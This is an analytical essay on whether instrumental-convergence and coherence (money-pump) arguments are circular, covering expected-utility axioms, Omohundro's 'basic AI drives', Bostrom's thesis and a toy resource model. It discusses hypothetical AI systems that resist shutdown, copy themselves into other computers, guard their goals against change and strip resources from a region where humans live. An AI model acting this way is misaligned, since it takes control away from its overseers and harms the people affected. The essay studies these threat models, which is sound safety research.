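# Instrumental convergence and resource-based coherence arguments: is the reasoning circular?

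## The two arguments and the suspected circle

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent (a person, firm or machine that makes choices) could use money whether it wants to cure malaria or collect stamps. A coherence argument is an argument, based on consistency of choice, that an agent which does not maximize expected utility will follow dominated strategies, and that capable agents will avoid doing so. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used both ideas, often together, to predict the behavior of very capable AI systems without knowing what those systems would want.

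Instrumental convergence and coherence arguments may depend on each other. Coherence arguments usually measure an agent's mistakes in money or some other resource, so they need a reason why losing the resource is a mistake. The obvious answer is instrumental convergence, the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. But the usual argument for this claim models agents as maximizers of expected utility, which is what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

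### Expected utility and its axioms

An agent maximizes expected utility by choosing the act with the highest probability-weighted average of the utilities, or numerical values, assigned to its possible outcomes. The expected utility of an act A is EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over its possible outcomes o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The utilities must represent more than a ranking of the outcomes, because changing them to 4, 2 and 8 respectively keeps the same order but makes leaving the umbrella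 the better choice, by 4.4 to 4.

Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. An argument that an agent has harmed itself by losing money therefore has to connect the money to something the agent values.

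Why should an agent's preferences fit such a formula at all? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they do if they satisfy certain conditions. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which yield various prizes with known probabilities. In its usual modern form it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
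- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for that agent, and some other gamble between them is worse.

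An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not describe what goes on inside the agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers have objected that one can also describe the same agent as failing to maximize expected utility, by attributing different degrees of belief to it. In the arguments below, "maximizes" means only that the agent chooses as if it were maximizing.

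### Money pumps

The axioms don't mention loss. The connection comes from the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with minus some payment. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new recruit to a university in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The recruit would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. The recruit prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each swap. After three swaps, the recruit has the original offer back, is $60 poorer, and is willing to make the same trades again.

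A recruit who knows the whole series in advance can escape this version by reasoning backwards. The recruit would accept the last trade, so accepting the second leads back to the full professorship minus a payment. The recruit prefers the assistant post to that, and so stops after one swap. Gustafsson repairs the pump by having the exploiter ask for the money first. The exploiter offers to let the recruit keep the full professorship for a small fee. A recruit who declines is offered the associate post, and after declining that, the assistant post. Declining everything means keeping the full professorship for free, but at the last step the recruit would take the assistant post. Foreseeing this, the recruit would take the associate post at the step before. The recruit therefore pays the fee at once, since the full professorship minus a small fee still beats the associate post. Even with full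 knowledge of the series, the recruit has paid for something that was free.

The fee is a loss only if the recruit cares about money. Gustafsson makes this explicit by defining a "souring" of an option as a version that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Losing money is just a convenient example. He also assumes that an agent who prefers X to Y would still prefer some slightly soured X to Y, so the agent would always accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to get what it prefers. Otherwise an agent could escape every money pump by preferring never to give anything up. Using this assumption, Gustafsson finds money pumps that he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

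### Outcomes and histories

An agent is outcome-directed if its preferences concern states of the world it can bring about, and not its own actions or the path taken. Preferences over histories may depend on the whole sequence of actions and observations, not just the final state. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only the final state counts, the airline has run a money pump, because the traveller is back at the start with less money. But the traveller wanted to see Paris for a bit, so the fares bought something they valued if the whole trip counts.

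Restating a point by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Grace illustrates this with the extreme example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. One can write a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. The creature maximizes the expected value of this function perfectly. Because one can write such a function for any behavior, saying only that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out no behavior. Grace thinks coherence still matters, because a real twitching creature might have conflicting internal preferences even if an observer can write a utility function that fits its behavior.

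The same problem arises in money pumps. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which could include the past. The recruit might then claim a special dislike of paying for the full professorship when it was available for free. If outcomes are described that finely, any violation of the axioms disappears. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This blocks the recruit's reply, but it requires a judgment about which differences an agent may rationally care about, and the axioms do not settle that.

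### The circle, premise by premise

The coherence argument, in the version that counts losses in resources, runs as follows.

- A1. Capable agents do not lose resources for nothing.
- A2. Agents that do not maximize expected utility do, in some situations, lose resources for nothing.
- A3. So capable agents maximize expected utility.

And the argument for instrumental convergence:

- B1. Capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes.
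- B2. Resources help to bring about most of the outcomes an agent might want.
- B3. So most capable agents value resources.

Steve Omohundro offered versions of both arguments in 2007 and 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the second its best-known statement in 2012. The suspicion of circularity is about A1, but A2 has its own critics. Elliott Thornley, for example, denies that avoiding money pumps requires an agent to have complete preferences.

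A capable agent would mind losing money for nothing only if it wanted money for its own sake or for what it buys. The argument is supposed to cover agents whose goals nobody knows, and many of those goals will not include money, so for many agents money can matter only for what it buys. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a simple example of this step. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and prefers any fruit to nothing. It pays a little for each trade around the cycle and ends with the fruit it began with. According to the paper, this is bad because, if money can buy all these fruits, the agent has in effect given up some fruit for nothing, and it wants all of them. The explanation is sound for this agent because the example stipulates both the taste for fruit and the market. Extending it to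 capable agents in general requires B3. John Wentworth, who has written at length on coherence, appeals to instrumental convergence at this point.

The argument cannot omit this step either. As AI Impacts points out, an agent that reviewed its trades could infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges each of which it liked. The trades show that the agent must revise some of its attitudes. We can conclude that it should revise its cyclic preferences, rather than its attachment to money, only if it has an independent reason to value money.

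In the other direction, B1 is A3 with the words "over outcomes" added. People who ask why a capable agent should be a maximizer often get a coherence argument. The support then runs from B3 to A1 to A3 to B1 and back to B3.

The added words matter because B1 makes two assumptions, and an agent can satisfy one without the other. Maximization requires that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and outcome-directedness requires that they be about outcomes. The twitching creature maximizes but is not outcome-directed, and a bag of gold would do nothing for it. The recruit in the dean's office is outcome-directed, caring about which post and how much money there is at the end, but the recruit's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. Money may still be useful to someone like that, in which case B could drop maximization and keep only outcome-directedness. Or there may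 be no stable sense in which money helps someone with such preferences, in which case B needs both assumptions.

Argument A can establish maximization at most. It even assumes something like outcome-directedness, since A2 does not apply to a traveller who thinks the round trip is worth the fare. Outcome-directedness therefore has to come from outside the circle, for instance from facts about how people build and train the agent.

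### Circular in what sense?

"Circularity" can refer to any of several faults, and a defender of the two arguments would have to answer each one differently.

The most serious fault is begging the question, where a premise is the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* quotes the logician Richard Whately's example of an argument that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to be perfectly free to express their sentiments. The premise repeats the conclusion in other words. In a less obvious form, a single term assumes the disputed point, as when someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, to an audience that disagrees about whether it is murder. The fault can also span more than one inference. Descartes's example was the believer who trusts the Bible because it is the word of God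 and believes in God because the Bible says so, with only each belief to support the other.

A and B are in the believer's position if B3 is the only reason to accept A1 and A3 is the only reason to accept B1. They may also share the fault of the capital punishment argument, since "for nothing" can assume the conclusion just as "murder" does. If a payment counts as "for nothing" only when a maximizer of expected utility would regret it, A1 assumes what A3 concludes. To fix this, a defender of A would describe the loss purely in terms of holdings (the agent has fewer coins and otherwise the same goods) and then give a reason to expect capable agents to avoid it that someone who doubts A3 could accept. One good reason of this kind would break the circle. Given A2 and outcome-directedness, A would then lead to B without depending on it.

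Whether an argument begs the question also depends on its audience. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* treats begging the question as a failure in debate and circular argument as a failure of evidence. A1 does not beg the question against someone who already agrees that advanced AI systems will guard their money, but that person and the arguer may still have no evidence for it. Neither failure makes an argument invalid. Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* notes that every question-begging argument is valid, and is sound if its premises are true. So if A and B turned out to be viciously circular, both conclusions might still be true, but the arguments would give no one a reason to believe them.

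A milder charge is that an argument depends on an unstated extra premise. "The agent has some use for money" could be such a premise in A, and outcome-directedness is one in any version of B stated only in terms of maximizing expected utility. Stating and defending the premise answers the charge, provided the premise is not one of the two conclusions reworded. Gustafsson's assumption about slightly soured options is a good example, because he names it and explains what it is for, so readers can reject it if they like. The argument then applies only to agents that satisfy the added premise, which is awkward for a claim about nearly all capable agents.

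Some circular reasoning is harmless. Suppose a hiker trusts a map because it agrees with the compass, and the compass because it agrees with the map. If the hiker has also checked the map against a church tower and the compass against the pole star, the agreement is a reason to trust both a little more. Fallacy Files gives the mathematical example of proving several propositions equivalent by showing that the first implies the second, and so on until the last implies the first. This proves that the propositions are either all true or all false, but not which. Similarly, A and B might show only that agents which guard their resources and agents which maximize expected utility over outcomes are largely the same agents, without showing that capable AI systems are among them.

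The two arguments can support each other only if each also has support that does not depend on the other. The claim that agents seek resources could be supported by a proof that having more of a resource lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, whatever its goals, or by a record of agents with very different goals acquiring the same things. The claim that agents are maximizers would need a reason to expect coherent preferences that does not start by measuring gains or losses of resources.

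## 2007 to 2012: Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made both arguments in two papers and several talks between September 2007 and March 2008. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself, and he wanted to predict how such software would behave after many rounds of rewriting. The longer paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), argues that self-improvement pushes every system toward the same design, the rational agent of economic theory. The shorter one, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

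His standard example is a chess robot. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, after a speaker on military robots suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, replied that even a chess robot could do harm. Unless its designers took great care, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

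### From a goal to a drive for resources

Omohundro begins the Memphis talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and whatever the system is made of. Because this is a definition, he doesn't argue for it, but every later step uses it.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space in which its programmers defined it, so more computing power would never lead the program to look for strategies outside chess. This seems right about an ordinary chess engine, whose only options are chess moves. But Omohundro's robot can act in the physical world and predict the results. The objection shows that his definition makes the robot outcome-directed from the start, and no later step gives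 a reason why it should be.

The next drive is self-improvement. A powerful enough system can change its own software or hardware, and a chess robot that speeds up its algorithms will play better in every later game. The robot therefore has a strong reason to improve itself, and it will try to get around any barrier its designers put in the way. This step requires little more than a goal and some ability to foresee the effects of actions. It does depend on a small assumption about resources, because a faster algorithm helps only if computing time was limiting the robot's play.

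The third step is rationality. Before changing itself, a system needs to be clear about what it wants, and if it wants to play both chess and checkers, it has to weigh one against the other. A utility function sets out these goals and their relative weights. Omohundro then cites the expected-utility theorem, which he takes to show that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or be open to exploitation. An exploited system "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". A system that can inspect its own design will look for such weaknesses and repair them. The first step supplies the values by which the system judges a benefit, and the second supplies its ability and motive to make repairs. This step adds the theorem and the idea that losing resources matters.

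The system then protects its utility function. It judges any proposed change by the function it has now, so an agent that loves books will resist becoming one that burns them. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself value revenge, and lets others see this, to deter attackers. This step relies on the utility function from the third step, though an agent with a plain goal and no utility function would have much the same reason to keep its goal.

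The last two drives are self-protection and resource acquisition. The robot will avoid being switched off because it couldn't then play chess. It will also want matter, space, time and free energy (energy available for doing work), because more of them helps with almost any goal. As Omohundro states it in Memphis, this argument needs only the goal from the opening definition and a fact about the physical world, and doesn't use the theorem. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the case for self-protection to the point that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should avoid being turned off if that would mean playing no chess.

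In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) does derive the drive for resources from maximization. He argues that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, so a system will develop resource-related subgoals to maximize expected utility. His work therefore contains two arguments for the same drive, and only the one based on expected utility could be part of circular reasoning.

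Maximization does add a rule for dividing resources, though. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considers two programs that share a fixed amount of memory S. If the first gets s and the second gets S − s, their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s). At the split that minimizes total running time, T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s), meaning that a little extra memory would speed up either program by the same amount. If it would speed up the first more, the system should move memory from the second to the first. He applies this "Resource Balance Principle" to examples ranging from computer hardware to the sizes of the heart and lungs. The principle requires a common scale for comparing gains. An agent with only a goal and some common sense could work out that more memory would help, but might not know which program should get it.

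### Driving in circles

Omohundro illustrates exploitation in the Memphis talk with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, it drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, because it prefers each city to the one before. It ends up where it began, with less time and fuel, and is ready to set off again. Omohundro says it is wasting its time and energy.

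The agent's preferences are only about the three cities. If it doesn't care about time or fuel, it loses nothing by making the trip, and if it enjoys driving, it benefits from it. To call the trip a waste, we also have to assume that the agent has some use for time and energy.

The premise can't come from the agent's preferences among cities, because they give no stable answer to whether fuel is good for it. Suppose the agent drives on whenever it prefers the next city and has enough fuel. With an empty tank, it stays in Chicago. Fuel for one leg makes it better off, because it ends in New York, which it prefers to Chicago. Fuel for two legs makes it worse off than an empty tank would, because it ends in Memphis and would rather be in Chicago. Fuel for three makes no difference, because it ends back in Chicago. The loss has to come from something else the agent cares about, such as the chess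 it could have been playing.

### Two measures of loss

Omohundro measures loss in two ways in his talks, sometimes in the same sentence. In the Stanford talk, he says that irrational systems will lose resources (money, free energy, space, time and matter) with no benefit "as measured by their own value systems". The first measure is the resources the system loses, and the second is whether it got anything it values in return. The argument changes depending on which measure makes the loss bad.

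If the agent's own values determine what counts as a loss, the argument needs no universal resource. A chess robot with circular preferences about opening moves could give up won games for each swap, and a stamp collector could give up stamps. Gustafsson's "sourings" work in this way, which avoids relying on instrumental convergence. But the agent must already have values stable enough to distinguish a loss from a gain. Omohundro's opening definition provides a goal, so the argument is not circular. However, the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the argument gives reason to expect only that a goal-seeking system's preferences will become more consistent, not that a system without goals will acquire them.

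Opportunities to exploit the agent may also be rare if exploiting it requires taking something it values for its own sake. Few people can take won games from a chess robot, for example. But nearly everything a machine does uses time and energy, so circular preferences could waste those in almost any situation. The resources on the list therefore make the argument seem relevant to AI systems in general.

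If instead losing anything on the list counts as a loss for any agent, Omohundro needs a reason why every agent should mind. He gave one in a talk in San Francisco in September 2007. Before stating the theorem, Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, says that any computation or physical work requires space, time, matter and free energy, and that for almost any goal it is better to have more of them. He then defines a vulnerability as something that "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". In Memphis he makes the same claim about resources last, as the reason for the drive to acquire them. So if the fixed list is the measure of loss, he already uses the premise of the last drive at the third step.

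Omohundro's reason for thinking resources are useful comes from physics. Moving a chess piece takes energy, however coherent the robot's preferences are. The usefulness of resources can therefore support both the case for rationality and the drive to acquire resources without depending on either. The argument would be circular if he instead believed resources were useful because rational agents maximize expected utility.

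The theorem adds no support to the conclusion about resources, because anyone who already accepts that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to mind losing energy can conclude directly that it has a reason to want more. If energy turned out to be useless for many goals, the case for rationality and the case for resource acquisition would both fail.

### What the expected-utility theorem proves

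In the Stanford talk, Omohundro said the theorem's basic content is that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources with no benefit. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links maximization to the four axioms, and resources and losses don't appear in it. It also takes probabilities as given, as with a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage (1954) and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) extended it to cases like horse races, where people disagree about the odds.

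In the San Francisco talk, Omohundro explains that it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in a complicated way must obey a particular set of axioms. He thinks the argument is much stronger if it shows that disobeying the axioms puts the system at a disadvantage, so he rebuilt the proof around the vulnerabilities that disobeying them creates.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) points out that the rebuilt proof leaves out completeness and so wrongly equates having no circular preferences with having transitive ones. In the driving example, suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York and New York to Chicago, but has no preference between Memphis and Chicago. Its preferences are not transitive, yet it drives from Chicago to New York to Memphis and stops there. Avoiding loops doesn't guarantee a full ranking of even three cities, let alone numerical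 utilities. Thornley adds that the proof also leaves out continuity, and that its treatment of known probabilities is a variant of a 1987 argument by Green, which assumes every axiom except independence.

The gaps affect premise A2 of the coherence argument, that agents which don't maximize expected utility will lose resources for nothing in some situations. They don't affect the chess robot's reason to want electricity.

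### Competitors and natural selection

Omohundro also gives a reason agents might avoid waste, whatever they care about. A trader who keeps losing money will eventually go out of business, even if the losses don't bother the trader. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro argues that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money. Competing species likewise exploit each other's irrational behavior, and natural selection tends to remove such behavior.

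Loss here is measured by survival or reproduction, which may differ from the agent's own view of what counts as a loss. In the San Francisco talk, Omohundro describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. He says the bird had exposed a flaw in its preferences, and his evidence is that it wasn't producing more offspring. Evolution can act on a bird whether or not the bird cares how many offspring it has. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more descendants.

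Selection could break the circle, since the claim that capable agents don't waste resources would then rest on which agents survive. But Omohundro points out that economics and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. The bird's ancestors never encountered bumpers, and he similarly explains that human irrationality appears mostly in situations our ancestors seldom met. Such selection would produce agents that are hard to exploit in familiar ways, but they could still be far from maximizing expected utility.

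Competition may not even do that much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv showing how competitive markets protect preferences that violate expected-utility theory, and work by von Widekind showing that such preferences can be evolutionarily stable. A market might protect these preferences because when a seller overcharges a customer who has them, a rival can win the customer by charging less.

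Omohundro returns to self-improvement to get from partial to full rationality. He argues that an AI system examining its own design would consider all possible vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. Grace later described a related pressure toward coherence. But the system suffers no external penalty for a weakness that no one exploits. It has a reason to remove the weakness only if it regards a possible future loss as bad, so the argument again depends on the system's own values.

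Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh doubt that this incentive would be strong. In *AI prediction case study 5*, they observe that people are exploitable in theory, and do fall for extended warranties, but generally don't lose money to blatant exploitation repeatedly. An AI system that could keep its losses equally small would feel little pressure to become fully rational. They write that an expected-utility maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but a system that isn't yet a maximizer has no reason to agree. This comes close to the suspected circularity, because wanting to remove every vulnerability is itself characteristic of a maximizer.

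They also think that becoming a maximizer could be dangerous for the system. If it left some of its values out of its utility function, it might later sacrifice them for tiny gains in the values it had included. They accept that AI systems could develop Omohundro's drives, but think that showing this to be very likely requires further assumptions.

Their use of humans as counterexamples is less convincing. They mention people who give up some of their cognitive ability for other pleasures, but a commenter on the post replied that we should expect people to trade a means for an end. People who spend money on trips to Tahiti still had a reason to earn it.

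### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom built on Omohundro's papers and generalized the idea. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might want only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring resources.

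Bostrom's account of intelligence connects the thesis's claim about what is useful to its prediction about what agents will do. By intelligence he means roughly skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He doesn't require the agent to be rational in any richer sense. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this man could be extremely intelligent, even if his preferences are irrational.

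Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to acquire resources because their value depends on what technology can do with them. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into faster computation, backup systems or defenses, and such projects could use up far more than one planet. This answers a doubt he raises first. People accumulate wealth largely for social purposes, such as gaining status and attracting mates, so a superintelligence without competitors might want only enough computing power to run its mind, perhaps along with some virtual reality.

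Acquiring resources would also come to take little effort. The agent would only have to build and launch one self-replicating space probe to start a process that could gradually settle much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to make better plans for the planet and to protect it.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. Agents without such technology may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the investment. An agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. If an agent isn't sure whether other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways he says we don't fully understand. And we can know that an agent has a reason to acquire resources without knowing how it will try to get them.

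### Does Bostrom need maximization?

Bostrom denies that the risk of being exploited through Dutch books gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favorable to an agent but together guarantee it a loss, and an agent is open to one if its degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. Bostrom is discussing beliefs, but the same reply works for preferences. For example, someone who never travels loses nothing by having circular preferences about cities.

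Means-end reasoning is enough to support Bostrom's more modest claim that agents with many different goals have a reason to acquire resources. The agent must have a goal about how the world turns out, see that resources would make success more likely, and prefer a higher chance of success, other things being equal. It doesn't need a preference between every two options. So he can replace premise B1, that capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes, with the weaker premise that they are good at finding means to goals about outcomes. The argument for instrumental convergence then no longer needs the conclusion of the coherence argument.

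Unlimited acquisition requires more than this. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximizer whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that it had succeeded, and keep acquiring resources for more checks. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, so that expected utility equals the probability of success. If another check would raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, it would raise expected utility by 0.0009. The agent will make the check even for this tiny gain, unless some other action has higher expected utility.

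Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers success to failure must also prefer a 99.99 percent chance of success to a 99.9 percent chance, because the higher chance replaces a 0.09 percent chance of failure with an equal chance of success and changes nothing else. But a maximizer with this preference won't necessarily keep checking forever. If each check lowered utility by 0.001, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent would stop, because the loss would exceed the 0.0009 gain from the higher chance of success. Bostrom therefore limits the example to cases where acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

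Another footnote also relies on numerical comparisons. Bostrom argues that an agent may keep expanding even if it cares exponentially less about resources the later it gets them. Resources in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it now, but whatever it would give up then to send a probe is discounted by the same factor. If the agent would gain g and give up c, and the discount factor for that date is d, it compares dg with dc, and which is larger doesn't depend on d. To make this comparison, the agent has to measure gains and losses on a common scale, which requires more than knowing that resources help with its goal.

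Someone who argues that agents will acquire resources without limit may therefore need to assume that agents are maximizers. The argument would be circular if the only support for that assumption were that agents avoid wasting resources. The modest claim doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on resources being useful for most goals. Omohundro and Bostrom supported that premise with physics and examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and offered a mathematical model.

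## 2015 to 2016: the first mathematical model of resource seeking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn Omohundro's informal argument into theorems. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) announced the work that November, before a poster presentation at an AI ethics workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's claims obvious. Still, a proof lets readers remove one assumption at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

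### Regions, resources and lunches

The model's universe consists of n separate regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action aᵢ there. A fixed rule Tᵢ determines the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ). The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates there.

After each action, the region returns a set of resources to the agent. The next pool consists of these returns plus anything the agent held back. Resources can be energy, matter, or technology, such as a machine that turns one material into another. Regions affect each other only through this pool.

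The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is a sum over regions, U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ). A strategy is a full list of actions and resource allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for every step. The agent chooses a strategy with the highest utility among the feasible ones.

The theorems use four definitions. Let Rᵢ be the resources the agent puts into region i at some step, and Fᵢ the resources it gets back.

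- A null action returns nothing new: Fᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ.
- The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region.
- A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that always returns at least what the agent put in (Fᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ) and at least once returns something new.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back. Their definition, read strictly, excludes solar panels because it doesn't allow even a temporary loss. The key to a storeroom is a better example, since the agent gets the contents and still has the key.

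### Three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns what the agent might do. If the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. The proof starts with an optimal strategy that takes only null actions in the region and replaces them with the cheap lunch. Every other region still gets the resources it had before, so it ends in the same state. Region i may end differently, but the agent doesn't care about that, so utility is unchanged. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so in that case the result holds whatever the agent's other goals are.

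Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent must take the resources. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning that the region adds the same constant k to utility whatever happens in it. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i, and let b be a plan for the other regions that relies on resources from a cheap lunch in region i. If U(b) > u, every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i, because plan b together with the lunch gives U(b) + k, while a strategy with only null actions there gives at most u + k.

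Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action in region i, because the agent gains more utility elsewhere than it could lose there.

The condition U(b) > u assumes that region i's resources are useful for this agent's goal. Theorem 2 derives from this that a maximizer will take them, but it doesn't prove that resources are useful for most goals. Later theorems about most reward functions addressed how common such goals are. Most of those theorems were based on a different model, according to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

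### A Bit Universe with two regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the theorems to a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). In each region, the agent can burn one bit per time step, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

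Take two regions of four bits each. Region A starts as 0011 and has weight 1. Region H, where we can imagine humans live, starts as 0101 and has weight 0. The agent starts with no energy and a utility of 2.

If it stays out of H, it can burn one of the 0s in A and use the energy to flip the other. A becomes X111, with a utility of 3. It can't do better, because reaching 4 requires flipping both 0s without burning anything in A. With energy from H, it can reach 4 in three steps:

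| Step | Actions | Region A | Region H | Energy left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0011 | 0101 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Burn a bit in H | 0011 | X101 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Flip a bit in A, burn another in H | 1011 | XX01 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Flip the last 0 in A | 1111 | XX01 | 0 | 4 |

Every optimal strategy ends with A at 1111, so it must get the energy for two flips from H, and it burns at least two of H's bits. In Theorem 2's terms, u is 3 and U(b) is 4.

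The agent has no use for H's other two bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the stronger result that every optimal strategy burns all of H, or all but one bit, when the regions the agent cares about contain at least as many 0s as H has bits. For example, if A had started as 0000, the agent would have needed all four of H's bits.

It also matters whether the agent can get energy elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant beyond Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could take those resources and Earth's too. They estimate that each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other biomass hold about 10⁸ joules more. But their reply works only if the agent can always use more. If the example had a third region of weight 0, with four bits to burn,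 the agent could reach 4 without touching H. Theorem 2 would then no longer apply. Theorem 1 would still guarantee an optimal strategy that burns bits in H, but other optimal strategies would leave H alone.

### Removing the assumptions

The result for H depends on five assumptions: the agent maximizes, it cares only about the final state, its utility adds up across regions, it is indifferent to H, and extra resources never hurt.

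An agent that doesn't maximize might accept any strategy with a utility of at least 3. It could then stay out of H, but it could also burn bits there. Herbert Simon proposed agents of this kind in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that they would be safe, because building a powerful maximizer to do the work would also meet the threshold.

The proof, however, assumes less than expected-utility maximization. Nothing in this universe happens by chance, so the agent never compares lotteries, and the independence and continuity axioms aren't needed. The agent only has to prefer 1111 in A to everything it can reach without H, and to choose accordingly. This still excludes some agents, such as one that prefers 1111 to X111, X111 to 0011, and 0011 to 1111. That agent has no best choice among these states, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it will want H's energy.

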